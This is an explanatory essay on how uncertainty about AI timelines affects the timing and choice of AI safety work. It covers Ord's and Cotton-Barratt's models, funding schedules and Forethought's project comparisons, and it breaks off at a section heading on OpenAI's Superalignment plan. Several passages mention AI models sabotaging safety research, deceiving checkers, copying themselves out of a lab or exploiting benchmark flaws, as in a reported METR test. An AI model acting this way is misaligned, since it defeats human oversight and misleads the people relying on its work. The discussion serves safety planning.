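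In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord expected growth in computing power to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards. Kwa's model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. At the growth rates Kwa assumed for January 2026, AI would take about five years to go from doing half of AI research tasks to doing 99%. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would take eight. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly, because researchers need computing power to test them, so a severe slowdown could push the 99% mark beyond ten years, though a mild one probably wouldn't.

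### Research can change before the economy does

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that, even if they are right about nearly everything they say about the economy, an AI lab doesn't have to wait for diffusion. It builds the tools, employs the people who use them and can reorganise its research without asking customers or regulators. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as the main contrast between Narayanan and Kapoor's account and *AI 2027*. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a lab, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress depends on repeated feedback between research and real-world use.

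METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that at least one lab has started down the first path. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Most of the dispute is about whether it will compound. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September before METR reported, Ramez Naam estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate falls from 2 to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic made its redactions while preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

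Narayanan also doubts that a lab can automate the most important part of research. AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers, so self-improvement might make models faster and cheaper without making them more creative. His group has tested this by giving AI agents research problems that people had solved but not yet published, and asking those people to judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the agents did all the engineering, but that the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this early evidence from two case studies. In September, Narayanan conceded that AI might overcome these limitations soon.

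His stronger argument is that superintelligence would still face bottlenecks outside the lab, such as clinical trials. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will cure most diseases soon after it automates AI research. It is much less reassuring about harm, because a model could sabotage safety research, deceive the people checking it or copy itself out of the company while working almost entirely on computers, with no need for outside customers. Any of these could happen before AI had visibly changed the economy.

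Narayanan accepts part of this. He thinks people can keep control as long as they remain involved at enough points in the research process, but could lose it if AI improves itself in a fully closed loop, without them. He considers closed-loop self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thinks much of the fear about self-improvement is overblown. But he agrees in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that letting AI develop its successors with little or no practical human oversight would be a bad idea, and he supports laws against it.

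A planner can expect slow economic effects and have little time for some kinds of safety work. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there may be decades to retrain displaced workers, but perhaps not to develop a method for supervising AI researchers. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Even on Erdil's figure, a supervision method that won't be ready until 2030 has at least a one in five chance of being too late.

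## Two models of when safety work is worth most

A planner who thinks AI is unlikely to take over AI research by 2028 might still do well to prepare for it, because few other people would have had time to prepare if it happened. Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out how to weigh early arrival against late, and their advice seems to conflict. In 2014 Toby Ord argued that most direct research on specific risks should wait. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that research aimed at early arrival deserved more effort than the probability of early arrival alone would justify.

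### Ord's five considerations

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gave one reason to do work later and four reasons to do it sooner. The examples below apply these reasons to safety research.

- Nearsightedness favours waiting, because people see distant problems poorly. A team that designed safeguards for advanced AI in 2016 did so before anyone had built a large language model, and may have had to redo much of the work.
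- Course setting favours starting early. If a lab discovers in the first year of a ten-year programme that its safety team is studying the wrong problem, it can redirect nine years of work. The same discovery in year nine saves only one.
- Self-improvement also favours an early start. Ord means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as software that cuts the time for an evaluation from a month to a week. A team gains more from it the more evaluations it still has to run.
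- Growth of the field is worth most when there is time for it to compound. A researcher who spends a year training three students loses a year of research but may add decades of it.
- Serial depth means that some steps can't begin until others are finished. Researchers need a working lie detector for AI models before they can test whether further training teaches a model to evade it.

Ord was least sure about serial depth. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead, not decades, and an early start risks working on the wrong problem.

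He guessed that nearsightedness could reduce the value of specific research to less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done now. So he wanted the next decade to go mainly to building up people, money and influence, with more research on particular risks after that. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, win academic respect or help with fundraising.

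This advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord relied on surveys that put the median date for human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. At 10% growth a year, effort put into growth multiplies about 17-fold in 30 years but only 1.2-fold in two years. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years can agree with all five of Ord's considerations but still disagree with his schedule.

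Nobody has measured whether the schedule was right for the decade it covered. The Effective Altruism Forum featured the Global Priorities Project version of the essay again twelve years later, and its curator asked readers whether the movement should have put more into funding, influence and growth. One reader replied that the movement had repeatedly taken people and money away from efforts that were growing well.

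### Why an unlikely early date can matter more

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) accepted most of Ord's reasoning but also accounted for uncertainty about when AI will arrive. If AI comes late, many people will have a chance to work on the problem, but if it comes early, only those working now can help, and each does a larger share of the total work.

How much that matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it often grows with the logarithm of the effort. Suppose a safety problem might take anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 person-years, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the true figure. Then every doubling of the total work adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 2,000 person-years to 4,000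 takes 2,000 more, while going from 20,000 to 40,000 takes 20,000 more for the same gain, so each extra person-year is worth a tenth as much.

In general, if *R*(*T*) is all the relevant labour done by date *T*, one more person-year raises the chance of success in proportion to 1/*R*(*T*). The extra work matters only if AI arrives at *T*, which has probability *p*(*T*), so the value of an extra person-year aimed at *T* is proportional to *p*(*T*)/*R*(*T*).

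Cotton-Barratt compared arrival within 20 years with arrival in the 50 years after that, and asked colleagues at the institute for estimates. The median answers were:

- early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival;
- current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, because of nearsightedness;
- the problem would receive ten times as many resources in total if AI came late.

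Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much, although that case was less than a quarter as likely. Taking the lowest answer to every question instead gives 0.12, and the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt wouldn't take the result at face value, but he thought it showed that the value of extra work doesn't differ by several orders of magnitude between the two cases.

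He also expected researchers to neglect the early case for psychological reasons. Work that prepares for something with a 1% chance of happening has a 99% chance of looking foolish afterwards, and few people want to risk twenty years of their career on those odds.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A safety field has 1,000 researchers and grows by 25% a year. It does 1,000 person-years of work in its first year and 1,250 in its second, or 2,250 in total. By the end of year ten, the total is about 33,250. There is a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives at the end of year two and a 90% chance that it arrives at the end of year ten.

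| Arrival | Probability | Labour done by then | Probability divided by labour, in units of 1/100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year two | 10% | 2,250 person-years | 4.4 |
| End of year ten | 90% | About 33,250 person-years | 2.7 |

Late arrival is nine times as likely as early arrival, but the field will have done almost fifteen times as much work by then, so an extra person-year is worth more if it's aimed at the early case. This holds as long as the probability of early arrival is above about 6%.

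Now suppose the extra person-year starts after a delay instead of immediately, perhaps because the lab has to recruit someone, and only the work finished before AI arrives counts. A delay of up to twelve months makes no difference, because the whole year of work still fits in before the early date. After that, each month of delay removes a twelfth of the full year's value in the early case. Delays this short don't affect the late case.

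| Delay before the work starts | Value in the early case | Value in the late case |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 months | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 17 months | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 18 months | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 24 months | 0 | 2.7 |

If the hiring delay is longer than about 17 months, the person-year is better spent on the late case. Real hiring delays can be longer or shorter than this. The threshold also depends on the forecast, and would be about 23 months if both dates were equally likely.

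Delay reduces the value of safety work by more than the probability of being too late suggests. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book with a five-year lead time keeps 80% of its expected value. In the worked example, a person-year delayed by 24 months has a 90% chance of being in time. But if the work would have been useful whether transformative AI came early or late, the delay cuts its total value by 62%, from 7.1 to 2.7, because it misses the early case, where it would have helped most. Ord acknowledged this effect and thought it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He still guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for both.

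The example can also mislead about people who will stay in the field. A researcher who starts today and stays will do two person-years of work by the early date and ten by the late one, so their work is worth 8.9 in the early case and 27 in the late case. The higher late figure isn't a reason to prepare for the late case first, because they can spend the first two years on the early case and switch if transformative AI hasn't arrived.

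### How much depends on the assumptions

The early case leads by a factor of only 1.6, and several reasonable changes to the assumptions reverse the result. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption changed | Value in the early case as a multiple of the late case |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| The field grows 10% a year instead of 25% | 0.8 |
| The field has already done 4,000 relevant person-years | 0.7 |
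| Success grows with the square root of labour, not its logarithm | 0.4 |
| Success is worth 50% more if AI arrives late | 1.1 |
| Half of today's work is out of date by year ten | 3.3 |

Slower growth helps the late case because fewer people join to share the work. The late case is ahead when growth is below about 14% a year, and the early case is ahead when growth is faster. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies many safety researchers and funders, at 10–25% a year, so either case could be ahead.

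Past work matters because Cotton-Barratt's total includes all work done before today. A field that had always grown by 25% a year and now had 1,000 researchers would already have done about 4,000 person-years of work. The early case would keep its lead only if less than about 40% of it were still relevant.

Logarithmic returns are the most fragile assumption, and Cotton-Barratt warned that this assumption was doing "quite a bit of work". Under logarithmic returns, doubling the labour already done halves the value of the next person-year. If doubling reduced that value by less than about 43%, the next person-year would be worth more in the late case. An article for the Global Priorities Project explains that returns also stop being logarithmic when part of the job is large and predictable. If making AI safe took at least 5,000 person-years of routine testing and security work, a field that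 managed only 2,250 before AI arrived would fail even with one more, so the extra person-year would be worth nothing in the early case.

The example also assumes that the problem is equally hard at both dates. In Cotton-Barratt's model, making a problem ten times harder doesn't necessarily change the value of an extra person-year. That value depends instead on how many orders of magnitude the difficulty might span, and he thought this would rarely change the comparison by more than a factor of two. But a factor of two is enough to matter here, because if the difficulty spanned twice as many orders of magnitude in the early case as in the late one, the early case's value would fall from 4.4 to 2.2.

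The value of success might also depend on when AI research is automated. Forethought estimates that a future in which humanity avoids an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if that automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by the end of 2027. This would narrow the early case's lead but not remove it. Forethought admits that it could easily have reached the opposite ranking on a different day.

The case for preparing for early arrival is stronger when the work won't carry over to year ten, but a team may be able to avoid the choice by doing work that will. A monitoring method built for one current model might help only in the early case and be worth 4.4, while a method general enough to last until year ten would be worth 7.1. The general version is the better choice unless making it general reduces the team's output by more than about 38%.

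### Work that attracts more work

Cotton-Barratt's calculation up to this point assumes that work done today doesn't change how much other people do later. His second model assumes the opposite, that adding 1% to the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on. The same 1% increase then adds more labour in a larger field, which exactly cancels the diminishing returns.

Suppose a recruitment drive in the worked example adds one researcher, and the larger field keeps attracting newcomers at the same rate. Total labour will then be 0.1% higher at both dates. That is 2.25 extra person-years by year two and 33 by year ten, but both increases add the same amount to the chance of success. The two cases therefore differ only in their probability, so the late case counts for nine times as much as the early one.

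This explains most of the apparent conflict with Ord. Recruitment, training and fundraising are useful mainly if AI arrives late, while research that draws nobody else into the field can be worth more if AI arrives early. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between his two models. Both models leave out some risks of growth, and Ord had warned that a movement that expands too quickly might lose its values or collapse.

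With the institute's median estimates, the second model made work on the late case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case. That result depended heavily on the odds given in 2015 to early arrival, which meant arrival by 2035. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, work on the early case would be 15 times as valuable as work on the late case in the first model and three times as valuable in the second. The estimates of resources are too old to rely on, but a planner who gives AI even odds of arriving by 2035 has much less reason to put growth first than Ord did.

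A 2026 post in the newsletter Multiplier applies similar reasoning to one career decision. A student is considering a master's degree in public policy that would fill 2027 and 2028 and make them 40% more effective from then until 2036. The post takes Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will be made and multiplies them by the leverage one person would have in each period.

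| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Before the adjustment, the degree scores 63 against 60 for starting work at once, because the student misses the first period but is 1.4 times as effective in the next two. After the adjustment, the degree scores 60 against 87, and it would have to double the student's effectiveness to break even. The multipliers come from a survey about a slightly different question and, according to the post, may be totally wrong. But the multiplier for the years before 2029 doesn't have to be as high as 3. With the other figures unchanged, anything above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice.

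### Spending money now or later

A funder can invest this year's budget and spend it in 2035, an option researchers don't have with their labour. Waiting earns a return and lets the funder learn more about the problem, but transformative AI may arrive before the funder spends the money.

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* starts from the rule of spreading a budget evenly over the years until AI arrives. A donor who knew that AI was five years away would give 20% of the budget each year, and one who knew it was ten years away would give 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, the donor can put half the money on each schedule, giving 15% of the total budget a year for five years and then, if AI hasn't arrived, 5% a year for another five.

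Michael Dickens's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021) models the choice in more detail. A philanthropist with a fixed amount of capital decides once per decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If the research falls short, everyone dies; otherwise, the philanthropist can spend any remaining money on other good causes. Dickens calculates the best spending schedule for three timelines.

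| Median date of AGI | Best rate of spending |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% of capital a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | Rises to about 3% a year near the median date |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the rate never exceeds 5%, even with a median timeline of only ten years. This is partly because the model assigns value to money left over after AGI. In an earlier draft that counted only survival, Dickens found much higher rates, and in some conditions it was best to spend everything at once. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a philanthropist who waits never has trouble finding staff.

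In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Cook and Corlouer found much higher optimal spending rates. In their model, a funder's only aim is to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, and each extra dollar spent in a given year achieves less than the last. The best rate for the 2020s was usually between 5% and 35% of capital a year, whereas they estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. With a median AGI date of 2030, they recommended about 35% a year if safety is hard and 25% if it's easy.

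With a median of 2040, difficulty had the opposite effect, and the best spending rate was about 8% a year if safety is hard and 18% if it's easy. Cook and Corlouer assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so early spending on a hard problem achieves little until the total is large enough to reach the steep part. A funder with time to spare should save until it can reach that part. The same exception weakens Cotton-Barratt's argument when a field is too small to finish the work by the early date.

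AI could make saving more attractive. Forethought suggests that funders may eventually be able to pay AI systems to do safety research, and so expand a project without recruiting anyone. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued for saving money for the intelligence explosion, while still spending perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on good opportunities now. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that funders learn to give well by giving and seeing what works, which takes years. A funder that had never made large grants would probably struggle to spend billions well in a few months. Saving also helps only if there is a period when AI can do useful safety research, people can still trust it, and the outcome isn't settled.

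A funder can choose a reasonable spending rate without knowing exactly when AGI will arrive. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039. Correcting a near-certain belief in the wrong timeline improved the expected outcome by roughly 20–40%, but shifting less than ten percentage points of probability from one timeline to the other made almost no difference. By that standard, a funder could ignore many small updates to published forecasts, but not one that moves a median from 2030 to 2027.

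## Forethought's comparison of short and long timelines, project by project

Cotton-Barratt's model treats all person-years of safety work as roughly interchangeable, but a lab has to choose between particular projects, and some take far longer than others to produce results. In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor compared projects under three arrival dates. They called the note rough. They set aside how likely each date is and tried to estimate leverage, meaning how much a given effort would change the outcome if that date turned out to be right.

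### Three arrival dates

In the three scenarios, AI becomes able to do all AI research without people by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading US labs | Probably the US, with a substantial chance of China | The US or China, about equally likely |
| AI in the wider economy | Limited outside software | A decade of spread at today's level or higher | Deep integration |
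| Progress after automation | Very fast, driven mainly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

In the 2027 scenario, safety researchers would have little time to use human-level AI before superintelligence arrived. Their community would have plenty of money from its investments in AI companies, but no time to spend most of it well. In the 2045 scenario, they might have a lot of human-level AI labour, but much of the important work could have moved to China, where they have less influence.

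When MacAskill and Taylor published the note, the end of 2027 was almost two years away. By November it was little more than one.

### What MacAskill and Taylor mean by leverage

MacAskill and Taylor separate work that makes an AI takeover less likely from work that improves the future if no takeover happens. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding a takeover and *V* the value of the future without one. If a takeover would leave nothing of value, the expected value of the future is *P* × *V*. Raising *P* by Δ*P* adds Δ*P* × *V*, and raising *V* by Δ*V* adds *P* × Δ*V*.

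Stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, for example, raises *V*. Doing so achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway, so it matters more when *P* is high. MacAskill and Taylor expect *P* to be higher on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and institutions will probably have more warning. They tentatively advise people working to raise *V* to plan for dates such as 2045.

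For work against takeover, the comparison depends on *V*, the chance of a near-best future. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *V* by multiplying the probabilities of four things: avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures to reflect or cooperate. Taylor's estimate was 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while MacAskill's was 0.044 and 0.068. Much of the difference comes from the probability of empowering people with good enough values, which Taylor put at 57% for 2027 and MacAskill at 16%. But most of the difference cancels out when they compare dates, and both put *V* highest for 2035.

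Taylor's probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. She should therefore value the 2035 future about 75% more than the 2045 one, not 93% more. Her ranking of the dates stays the same.

On these figures, removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as removing about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. MacAskill and Taylor think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would remove at least that much more risk on the shorter timeline. They doubt that funders would, since money is hard to use well when there's no time to train people or build organisations. They conclude that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if automation comes in two to ten years, and that direct work is best suited to the near end of that range and funding to the far end.

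The advice for direct workers depends mainly on Δ*P*, which Forethought doesn't estimate, and it has to be combined with a timeline forecast. Suppose a researcher could remove two percentage points of risk in the 2027 scenario and one in the 2035 scenario. The 2027 scenario would still deserve priority only if it were at least two thirds to three quarters as likely as the 2035 one.

### Delaney's case for planning early

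In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney leans further towards short timelines. Like Cotton-Barratt, he argues that each person counts for more when few others have time to help. He adds that near-term AI is easier to predict. Researchers preparing for 2028 can reasonably guess which companies will matter and how their systems will work, but those preparing for 2045 may be studying the wrong technology. People who plan for early arrival also have time to change course if they are wrong, unlike people who plan for late arrival.

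Delaney makes an exception for community building, and perhaps for some international agreements, which can't be rushed at the end. His other reasons to plan for later dates are that many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years, and that a later US administration may be more open to AI regulation. *Timelines to what?*, the Multiplier post about the master's degree, argues that a degree is still valuable if AI comes late, whereas researchers planning for a late date also have to guess what AI development will look like by then.

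According to Delaney, if the overall risk from AI is low, most of it may come from AI arriving unusually early, so people should concentrate on that case. But if the risk is very high, humanity may have a realistic chance only if AI arrives late, which is a reason to concentrate on late arrival instead.

An S-shaped success curve can explain why extra effort matters more in the early case for some projects and in the late case for others. On a logistic curve, a little extra effort changes the chance of success, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50%. Suppose early arrival has a 20% probability. If a project's chance of success is 50% in the early case and 95% in the late one, extra effort matters about five times as much in the early case, which just outweighs that case's lower probability. If the chances are 1% and 20%, effort matters about 16 times as much in the late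 case, which is also more likely. Two researchers with the same timeline could therefore reasonably choose opposite projects.

Delaney suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which there is a 30% chance of arrival. On the invented timeline whose median fell in year 4, that date is the end of year 2. But he thinks staff at leading labs should concentrate on very short timelines and school pupils on longer ones, even if they agree about the probabilities.

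### What each kind of project needs

A detailed plan for reducing risk with existing techniques needs people who know what a lab can already deploy and managers willing to adopt the plan. It could start to help within weeks. MacAskill and Taylor think such plans are most valuable on short timelines. A plan based on 2026 techniques would probably need rewriting well before 2036.

Evaluations can also be quick to build, but better models make them obsolete, as METR's shortage of long tasks illustrates. A lab preparing for transformative AI in ten years has more reason to keep a team that can build new tests than to build a particular test now.

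Interpretability researchers need access to models and enough time to test whether a method works on more than one of them. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, thinks interpretability could plausibly be useful in the short term. He contrasts it with agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. Parts of agent foundations may be decades from practical use if people have to do all the work.

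A lab can make some security improvements quickly, such as restricting who may copy a model, but redesigning hardware or data centres takes much longer. Both kinds protect whatever model the lab has at the time, so security should be useful on almost any timeline. A lab's security matters less if the lab falls behind, though, and MacAskill and Taylor think other companies or a government project could plausibly overtake today's leaders by 2035.

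Recruiting students takes a long time to produce results, so MacAskill and Taylor consider outreach in schools and universities much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. They say the same of building an AI safety field in China, partly because it would take a long time and partly because China is more likely to lead AI development later. Delaney similarly expects work on Chinese domestic policy to matter more on medium and long timelines.

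A reader of Delaney's post suggested a grid of projects and dates, because people still have to work out what to do from general considerations. The table below is one attempt. An asterisk marks an inference that none of the named writers makes. Ratings are comparable across dates within a row, but not between projects. The middle column is mostly inference because Forethought has no five-year scenario.

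| Project | AI in about 2 years | AI in about 5 years | AI in about 10 years | Support for entries without an asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans using existing techniques | Most valuable | Useful with regular revision* | Mostly out of date* | Forethought |
| Evaluations | High value if tools and staff exist* | High value, but tests need replacing* | Value mainly in methods and experienced staff* | None |
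| Interpretability | Some plausible uses | Time to test methods on several generations of models* | High value, though AI may do much of the work* | Nesov |
| Theoretical alignment | Mainly guidance for AI researchers | Mainly guidance for AI researchers | Still mainly guidance, with more for AI to build on* | Nesov |
| Lab security | High value from quick measures* | High value, with time for deeper changes* | High value if the lab is still a leader* | None |
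| Training new researchers | Low value for student outreach | Moderate value* | Higher value | Forethought and Delaney |
| Safety field in China | Lower value | Moderate value* | Higher value | Forethought and Delaney |

Security and evaluations look useful whenever transformative AI arrives, which makes them attractive to a lab that is unsure of its timeline. But those two rows are entirely inference, and a security engineer could easily dispute them.

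### Research that AI might finish

The case against slow projects weakens if AI can finish them. Nesov argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme can be useful, because people can hand it to AI once AI is capable of research. Suppose a theorist spends two years trying to define what it means for an AI system to accept correction. She leaves some precise definitions, several failed attempts and a list of open problems. No lab can apply this work yet, but somebody could later instruct AI to continue it. Without it, people would have to rely more on AI's judgement about which directions are worth pursuing.

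This argument works even for someone who is certain that AI will arrive soon, but somebody still has to decide to run the research. Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, pointed out that a lab's leaders won't assign AI labour to a research direction they don't respect, so theorists need credibility and a widely accepted explanation of how their work would help. John Wentworth answered that outside researchers wouldn't need the leaders' permission as long as at least one leading lab kept selling access to its models.

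Others thought labs might keep most of their computing power for themselves, or stop offering their best models to the public. Even a 90-day delay in access could mean a large gap in ability if progress were fast enough. The unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic make this worry more plausible, though they don't show how long a lab would keep its best models private.

Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, guessed that short timelines make long-range research about ten times less useful. If so, a theory project is still the better choice only if it would otherwise be worth more than ten times as much as the alternative. He also warned that a mistaken theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. Nesov gives a good reason to think unfinished theory is worth something, but little reason to think it is worth more than monitoring or interpretability work that a lab could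 use next year.

The plan also requires people to trust what AI produces. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could mislead people even if AI isn't trying to sabotage it. They say AI's research will contain errors that nobody notices on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People could also combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion. For example, ten tests with the same blind spot might look like ten independent reasons to believe a model is safe. The blog post of the same name adds that AI's errors may be harder to spot than a human researcher's, partly because AI is under more pressure to produce research that humans approve of.

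This is a serious problem for Nesov's proposal because agent foundations contains many fuzzy tasks. The theorist's notes might keep AI working on the right question without helping anyone tell whether its answer is correct. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that empirical alignment research is easier to hand over than conceptual research because it is easier to check. If he is right, a theorist who expects AI to take over the research soon should spend much of her time on ways to recognise a good answer, such as a set of difficult cases that any adequate definition must handle.

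### Waiting for better tools

AI already writes code quickly, so some researchers argue for postponing projects that consist mostly of engineering. Suppose a project would take 12 months with today's tools but six months with the tools available a year from now. A team that waits a year will do half the work but finish in month 18 instead of month 12. With the same improvement in tools, a team would finish sooner by waiting a year only if the project would take more than two years today, and only if the team couldn't switch to better tools partway through.

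*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* gives an example more favourable to waiting. A team could complete one big project in seven months, or spend six months on ten small ones and then complete the big one in another two. The second plan delays the big project by only one month, but it assumes that within six months better tools will cut the work on that project from seven months to two. If the tools don't improve, the big project will finish in month 13. A team with a deadline in month 10 would then miss it, but would have finished three months early if it had started with the big project.

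While it waits, the team can write a detailed proposal, so that the AI that takes over the work needs less insight of its own. Some engineering is also worth doing now because it prepares for automation. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating a procedure that people designed from automating research itself, including coming up with ideas. Many safety procedures may already be ready for the first kind of automation, and a lab that builds the surrounding software now can plug in better models later.

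The savings will vary by field. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors that affect how easily AI could speed them up, including the quality of feedback, the length of tasks and the need for new ideas. The weighted scores for the five safety areas were:

- 5.93 for evaluations of dangerous capabilities;
- 5.78 for AI control, which limits the harm an untrustworthy model can do;
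- 5.53 for interpretability;
- 4.76 for scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI on work they can't easily check;
- 4.04 for alignment theory.

Even theory's low score may be too high, because almost three quarters of it comes from one factor, its small need for computing power. Without that factor, theory would score 1.6 and evaluations 5.2.

Research that makes AI more capable averaged 6.45, against 5.21 for safety research, which suggests that AI will probably speed up capabilities research first. The analyst spent about a week on the scores and combined their ratings with those of chatbots, so small differences mean little. One critic argued that longer tasks will slow capabilities research more than safety research, because researchers can't quickly tell whether a new system is better at work that takes it weeks.

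Automation of well-specified mathematical and theoretical work may already be catching up with automation of empirical machine learning. David Demitri Africa tentatively estimated that it would lag by 6 to 12 months, based partly on scores of about 50% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. AI has since reached 94% on the benchmark. A theorist who needs a proof of a stated theorem has a good reason to wait for AI, or to use it now. But the benchmark consists of problems with known answers, so it provides little evidence about AI's ability to decide which theorems would make AI safer.

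Trust is less of an obstacle for engineering than for theory. Anthropic called some of its own automated alignment research comparatively safe because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, measures whether a fix works. But a model can exploit flaws in a benchmark, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Postponing a project also works only if AI becomes both capable and trustworthy while there is still time to do the work. A monitor for catching sabotage by AIs doing research is a poor project to postpone, because a lab needs one before it can safely let those AIs build anything important, including better monitors.

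### Whether human understanding adds to AI labour or multiplies it

Some people expect AI to do most safety research in the final months before superintelligence, so that human research today would matter little. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* traces this view to an additive model of how human and AI research combine, in which making AI safe takes a fixed amount of research and it doesn't matter who does it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge AI's research, so AI labour achieves more when those people understand the subject better.

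If people contribute *H* and AI contributes *A*, the additive total is *H* + *A* and the multiplicative total is *H* × *A*. When *A* is 10, doubling *H* from 1 to 2 raises the additive total from 11 to 12, a gain of 9%, but doubles the multiplicative total from 10 to 20. A lab could reasonably postpone most research under the additive model, but under the multiplicative model it should build expertise now, even if AI will soon redo everything its researchers produce.

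The multiplicative model fits some people's experience. One reader reported getting value from language models only on subjects they almost understood already, because otherwise they couldn't recognise a convincing wrong answer. But another reader doubted that a shortage of expert supervisors would hold research back for long. He thought the main obstacle would be labs' inability to use their most powerful models safely, so work on scalable oversight would help every field, including the theorist's own. The reply was that nobody can measure how safe a deployment is without the fundamental research that was supposed to follow the oversight work.

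If people can trust and use only a share *q* of AI's work, the additive total becomes *H* + *qA*. When *q* is zero, only human research contributes, so doubling it doubles the total and the argument for postponing it disappears. The multiplicative total becomes *H* × *qA*, which is zero when *q* is zero, however well people understand the subject. Expertise is still valuable if it helps people check more of AI's work and so raises *q*. Oversight research also aims to raise *q*, and it can do so for many fields at once.

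The reader who favoured oversight sorted the work to do beforehand into three groups: solving the problems that stop people from using AI for research safely; working on problems that AI won't speed up much, such as policy and very conceptual questions; and looking for problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones AI can solve quickly. *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* also argues against leaving everything to the end, because researchers already have plenty of open problems that seem useful to work on now.

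Improving the skills AI lacks for safety research, especially conceptual reasoning, could speed up that research, but it could also speed up capabilities. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* warns that the same weaknesses may be holding back AI research in general. Faster capabilities progress would leave less time for projects that can't be hurried.

The timeline also affects how much time people will have to use trustworthy AI. MacAskill and Taylor expect very little time between human-level AI researchers and superintelligence in their 2027 scenario, and possibly much more in the later ones. They note that many methods of preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones, which is harder when each new model is far ahead of the last. A lab that expects automation in 2027 therefore can't safely assume that AI will finish whatever its staff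 leave undone. It has good reason to assign staff to oversight and control first, and to postpone the large engineering projects it could do without.

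## OpenAI's four-year Superalignment plan, and the plans of other labs

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to learn how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI planned to have AI do most of the work, but it disbanded the team after ten months. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also thought powerful AI might arrive soon, but they prepared for it with different projects and people. Experiments from 2026 give some idea of how much safety research AI can do.

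### The plan OpenAI announced

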